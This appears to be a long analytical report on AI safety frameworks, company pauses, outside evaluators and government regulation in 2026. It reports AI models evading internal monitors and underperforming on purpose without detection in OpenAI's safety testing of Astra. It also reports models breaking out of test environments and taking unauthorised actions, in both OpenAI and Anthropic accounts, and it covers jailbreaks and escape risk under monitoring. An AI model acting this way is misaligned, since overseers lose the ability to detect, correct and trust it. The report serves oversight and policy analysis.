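On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

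OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that settled the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

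Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. The decision took some judgement, because the definition of Critical requires attacks on "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples mostly concern a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. A company in a greater hurry could have rated the same results High and claimed to have followed its rules.

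### Were the safeguards good enough?

The rating required OpenAI to guard against criminals misusing Astra and against Astra attacking systems without permission. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to resist "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

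That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, such as classifiers to detect misuse and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission by giving it extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around the July attack on Hugging Face and had trained Astra to respect this kind of restriction, so Astra could still misbehave in other ways in new situations.

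OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first offered its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

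OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write down anything incriminating, which makes monitoring a weaker safeguard. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it did so without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that the testers had instructed it to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. A company can reasonably release a model that is better behaved but harder to monitor, though it then relies more on the model's good behaviour and less on its own ability to detect bad behaviour.

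OpenAI also seems to have worked out much of what a Critical model requires while it already had one. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026. OpenAI mentioned no finished revision when it announced Astra's rating two weeks later.

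### What a safety case adds

A capability threshold sets the point at which a company needs safeguards, and a safety case is meant to show that those safeguards work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to train, as well as to release.

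When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, a company following a threshold rule can go ahead unless a test reveals a dangerous capability. If the company needs a safety case, it has to wait until it can give good reasons for believing the model is safe.

For years, the simplest reason to release a model was that it was too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence in releasing them. It listed other arguments a company could make about misalignment: that the model shares human values, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch misaligned behavior, or that the model has no means of causing harm. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks the ability to do serious harm, so it has to rely on these other arguments.

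OpenAI has begun to ask for evidence of alignment before large training runs. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In November it arranged for outside assessments to complement its own safety cases for models during training and internal use.

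Mowshowitz says that Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Any one of these claims could be wrong without disaster, so together they are more reassuring than any one alone.

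How much more reassuring it is to have both isolation and monitoring depends on whether they would fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of trying to break out during a training run, a 5% chance of getting through the isolation if it tries, and a 20% chance of going unnoticed by the monitors. If these are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1%. But a model clever enough to get through the isolation may also be clever enough to hide. If the monitors would miss 80% of such models, the chance rises to 0.4%. This worry is more than theoretical, because Astra is able to evade monitors.

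A safety case can also be written to justify whatever the company already wanted to do. It needs a reviewer who knows enough to find its weak points, has enough access to check its evidence, and has no stake in the decision.

### When companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic made five notable decisions to stop or wait in 2026, leaving aside the restrictions on Astra:

| Decision | Stated reason | Length | Cost | Outcome |
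|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | The July attack and Astra's possible Critical rating | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" to research | Work resumes with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and outside cyber tests, disclosed 31 August | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | About 150 product engineers moved to other work | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the announcement |
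| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | Safety and security work | No length given | "A real competitive cost" | OpenAI calls for shared standards |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | Sales of a finished model | OpenAI keeps the model from the public |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run, announced 30 November | "A higher standard of safety" | At least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals | Pretraining to begin in January if safety work has gone well |

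OpenAI's first response to the July attack was broader than the two-week pause. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a safer way to run code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. A significant amount of work with Astra was still on hold in mid-August.

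The new monitoring will use more resources over time than the pause did. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, which would mean about 2,000 extra chips for a run that needed 10,000.

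Anthropic's problem was different because testers had accidentally given its models internet access, so the models had not technically escaped their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Isolating the tests correctly would have prevented the break-ins whether or not the models were well aligned. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolation. It stopped developing new product features, moved the product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved pretraining researchers to safeguards and security.

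Anthropic's pause was partial. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of them, and paused the riskier training environments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, about two weeks after OpenAI. For much of August, therefore, the public could not have known that both companies had slowed down.

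The November delay is the only one of the five that a company presented as purely precautionary. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei said no specific security incident or concern prompted it. Anthropic postponed an actual start date, which goes further than a general promise to be careful. But Lifland's group of forecasters expects the first six weeks of delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so the delay may not set Anthropic back much or benefit everyone else much.

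### The rules became looser

Companies had weakened some of their written promises before they began to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would replace hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grade its own progress, according to a news report that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. The new policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

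Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stopped while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This is a serious argument if the others really would continue, but any company in a race can make it, and a company that is losing can make it most easily.

OpenAI had allowed for a similar argument in April 2025. Under its framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

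The reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get equally good help from another company's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's may do little to stop them. The reasoning makes much less sense for a misaligned model, because a model that escapes from OpenAI does further damage no matter how many others have already escaped.

The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the careless developer prevents a complete collapse in standards, but still allows a large fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's scored 8. If a rival released a model with safeguards that scored 2, OpenAI could go down to 3, provided it judged that overall risk would hardly change. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

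Anthropic gave up a promise to pause in February 2026, but it still paused some training that summer and delayed more in November. Its defenders can say that judgement worked better than a rigid rule would have. But a binding promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it, and none of these decisions shows what Anthropic would do if pausing threatened its market position.

### The race to the top

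Amodei's "race to the top" works largely through recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic hired, he writes, came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry.

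There is some evidence that companies copy one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. More recently, after Amodei committed Anthropic in September to admitting embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them on the same terms.

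Looser rules can also spread this way. OpenAI allowed for weaker requirements in 2025 and Anthropic gave up its pledge in 2026, both because of what competitors might do. Each change makes it harder for the next company to defend a stricter rule, though nobody has shown that Anthropic was copying OpenAI.

Mowshowitz accepts that recruits can influence rivals, but thinks Anthropic is running two races at once. He argues that by racing to superintelligence, it encourages others to do the same, as well as spreading whatever good practices it has. He considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he doubts that the good practices justify the added racing. He also notes that Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place, though with less influence. Whether the lead is worth the extra speed therefore depends on how much influence the company would lose in second place,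 which neither of them has measured.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Before September, companies kept considerable control over outside evaluations. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about the test. Earlier in the year, METR had tried out a wider assessment of risks inside AI companies. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it stands by its conclusions but tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A reader commented that a voluntary evaluator has to protect its relationship with the companies it evaluates.

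After the July attack, OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

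Longer visits have been more productive. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several weaknesses. It had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. These monitors are an important part of both companies' case that they can safely use powerful agents, so it is useful for outsiders to look for ways around them.

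Embedded evaluators should be able to go further, because they see more than the system they are asked to test. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. Customer data, confidential legal advice and the models' architecture remain off limits.

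Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks and needs approval before it publishes. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

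No outsider could have produced METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speedup without this access, but Anthropic's redactions show that even narrow categories of withheld information can include the best evidence.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions without detection | Four months | OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
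| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No length given | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | No length given | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

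Mowshowitz calls these good partners and worthwhile projects but does not think they fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessments are short, the assessors cannot read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he sees as an embedded evaluator's main job. For example, an assessor could confirm that a monitor works well without learning that a team had switched it off to meet a deadline.

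In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says conversations with employees matter because employees tell an evaluator what it has missed. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This requirement is likely to discourage the people with the most worrying things to report.

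Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had accused them of improperly sharing information while working with outside researchers. They may have a grievance, but they also know how OpenAI treats outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating over small improvements in access after its chief executive had promised more.

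OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so in its report. OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. These protections are useful, even if assessors have narrower access than employees.

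ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented the programme as fulfilling the accord it signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's broader pledge. He thinks Anthropic's arrangement also falls short of full employee-like access, because both companies have intellectual property to protect. On the published terms, though, METR has more freedom at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI. The race to the top did lead OpenAI to copy Anthropic, but so far it has adopted the label more fully than the level of access that Anthropic gives.

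Both companies still choose their own evaluators. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiner for asking unwelcome questions, an AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement. Until someone else appoints the evaluators, outsiders should pay attention to which ones leave and why.

### Rules or incidents?

The frameworks affected how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI had defined what counted as Critical more than a year earlier, so its staff knew what to test for, and the test results led to tighter controls and restricted access. Without that definition, OpenAI could more easily have released Astra in August as an impressive new model with somewhat better safeguards.

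Incidents played a larger part in the pauses. In August, OpenAI cited both the July attack and Astra's test results, but it had stopped the riskiest work immediately after the attack, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Anthropic paused training environments after its own break-ins. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because staff were concerned about unauthorised behaviour, and it did not say the model had crossed a new threshold.

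The July attack also exposed a gap in the framework. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. But the attack happened during a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the test.

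Neither explanation fits Anthropic's November delay well, because Amodei cited no incident and no rule required the company to wait. The delay came weeks after METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research, and the company had already warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Those facts may have influenced Amodei, but he presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he wants.

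Self-improvement will be a harder test of whether a framework can stop a company before something goes wrong. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it helps produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation). A company that relied on the second measure could finish three generations in the three months it spent confirming the trend, before the rule required it to halt.

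## What have governments decided?

By early December 2026, several governments had made AI rules that companies cannot change, unlike the safety rules companies write for themselves. Most of these government rules specify what a developer must test, disclose or report to release a model. None limits how fast companies may develop AI or how capable it may become.

### Conditions for release

Five measures show the range of what governments ask of developers:

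| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | In force | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits, oversight by a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
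| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
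| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | August 2023 | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension of the service |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of the five. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)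 also quotes a promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had done this during tests.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither names a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's own board. The four layers do not require the company to publish those reports or to stop training if a control fails. This helps explain how OpenAI could present its outside assessor programme as fulfilling the accord despite limits on what the assessors may see. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn its steps into law.

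SB 53 also lets a company write its own safety framework, but the company must then follow what it publishes. This gives some legal force to promises like the one Anthropic dropped in February, although a company can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Large developers must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally, so the law covers some of what happens before release. The penalties are small for companies as large as Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

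Two other state measures concern who checks the company's work. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but certifiers competing for customers might have been lenient to attract them.

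California and the EU both use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. If 100,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but as methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then in a little over three years a developer could match a model just over California's threshold today with a tenth of the compute, and none of the law's requirements would apply to the new model.

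The European Commission has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model itself, and order a company to restrict or recall it. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would cost Anthropic about $2 billion, based on its third-quarter rate. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission could take a model away from European customers, but it could not stop an American company from using the same model at home to build the next one. By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how willing it is to use them against a large developer.

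China's regulators have more control over release than American ones do, since they can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a security assessment. They focus largely on what the chatbot tells people, because their rules require its output to uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in China. Official policy otherwise encourages the fast spread of AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

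### Federal or state law?

The American state laws may not last, because Congress can preempt (override) them. The technology industry has sought preemption for more than a year so that companies would face one national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

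President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

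Even so, federal pressure can change state law before a court rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 the governor signed a milder replacement, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

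Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a law much like California's. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law although the industry had asked for a veto.

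The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill closest to a national standard for frontier AI. It would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous development, and it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

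An earlier draft by the same two representatives had already met opposition over preemption. It proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to strike down state rules.

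On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Laws can differ in several ways at once, so somebody would sometimes have to decide which was more protective. For example, a federal law might require incident reports within ten days, with fines of up to $10 million, while a state law required them within three days, with fines of up to $1 million. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that few such conflicts arise.

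Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would be the first federal law to deal directly with the subject, though it would not make companies slow this work down. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. From January the party will have at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill there, and 56 in the Senate, where it would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

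Trump therefore has a lot of influence over any federal law. According to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws without creating a new regulator. A bill that kept the stricter state laws would give him little of what he wanted.

### Who may buy the chips

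The US government has acted much more forcefully on who may build advanced AI. Companies need a licence to export advanced chips to China, and deliberate violations can lead to prison.

The effect of these controls depends heavily on how officials use them. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a step below its best, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. That is probably several times as many as GPT-6 Astra's training used, though chips vary greatly in power. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the Chinese have ordered few of them because they want to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should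 involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this. It requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A week later the department added seven firms to a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company it had investigated for suspected smuggling. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the interim rule.

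Congress may make the restrictions harder to relax. Leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, lists other measures planned for December, including tracking licensed chips and giving Congress more oversight of licences.

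Trump has suggested a more flexible policy, telling Fox News that the United States could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China would then stay roughly a fixed distance behind instead of losing access for good. Either policy restricts Chinese developers' access to chips without requiring American developers to slow down.

### Pace, kind and openness

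Trump has ruled out anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his name for AI in general, and opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. In November he said that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the accord is probably the best guide to how much regulation he will accept.

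Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

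On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The order also complicates a ban on superintelligence, because if the term covers all AI, the ban would seem to prohibit chatbots. Legislators can avoid this by carefully defining the banned systems by what they can do.

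Governments have limited the kinds of AI people may use mostly by banning particular uses. The EU, for example, bans social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse for it. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA reports that neither side put this in a written statement, and Bessent did not explain what counts as major. The agreement would arguably allow a commander to approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

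None of the five measures prohibits a company from publishing a model's weights, so developers still decide whether to release them. The EU exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those it considers a systemic risk.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their announcements were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". They had already held a first dialogue that month as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

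The channel could be useful in an incident like the July attack. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately. But the announcements left out details the channel needs in order to work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and which person on each side will answer.

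Bessent expected the two sides to use the November exchange to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, describes a more detailed agenda. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report. The post also calls for more countries to have a voice.

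The two agendas fit together fairly well, but the governments disagree about where talks should lead. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to its foreign ministry in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump rejects global regulation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. His statement about human control sets a goal but does not commit China to any limits.

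UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the United States had confirmed their next dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries already have some rules of this kind, so this may be an easier subject than a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

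### The case for doing little

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state laws make it hard to operate nationwide. At a debate on 1 December, he gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

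This argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against the few that govern frontier models. No small business trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure also covers state AI laws in general and depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

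Karnofsky offers a more persuasive reason for restraint when he warns about writing rules before anyone understands the risks. Rules on disclosure and incidents produce the evidence needed to set better limits. A voluntary accord can also start at once, whereas New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect only in January 2027.

But information is useful only if someone can act on it in time, and SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents. If Amodei is right about what a badly aligned swarm could do within a year, a report two weeks later would mainly help investigators afterward. The accord relies mostly on the companies that need supervision least, because any signatory could leave without legal penalty and companies that never signed have made no commitment.

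The administration is willing to intervene in the industry when it cares enough about the result, so it cannot easily defend its choice not to intervene over the pace of AI development as a general reluctance to interfere in business. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's directors to reinstate him, and they did. The administration also decides which foreign customers may buy Nvidia's chips.

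If governments don't set the pace, companies and their investors will, under commercial pressure. Waiting may also leave legislators too little time. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 and it took as long to come into force as New York's, companies would not have to comply until mid-2028. The burst of discoveries that Pachocki fears could begin before then, and developers will have made other choices that are hard to undo.

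Blocking state AI laws is also a decision about how AI is developed if Congress doesn't adequately replace them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and plans to reintroduce his own bill in the coming session. If a three-year freeze came with weak federal rules, the main conditions on frontier AI development in the US until about 2030 would be the ones companies had set for themselves.

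## Does caution by one developer or country hand the lead to another?

Companies and governments that decline to slow down usually say that somebody else would carry on. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly for this reason, and President Trump makes the same argument about China. Whether caution would give a rival the lead depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader.

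### A model of a race

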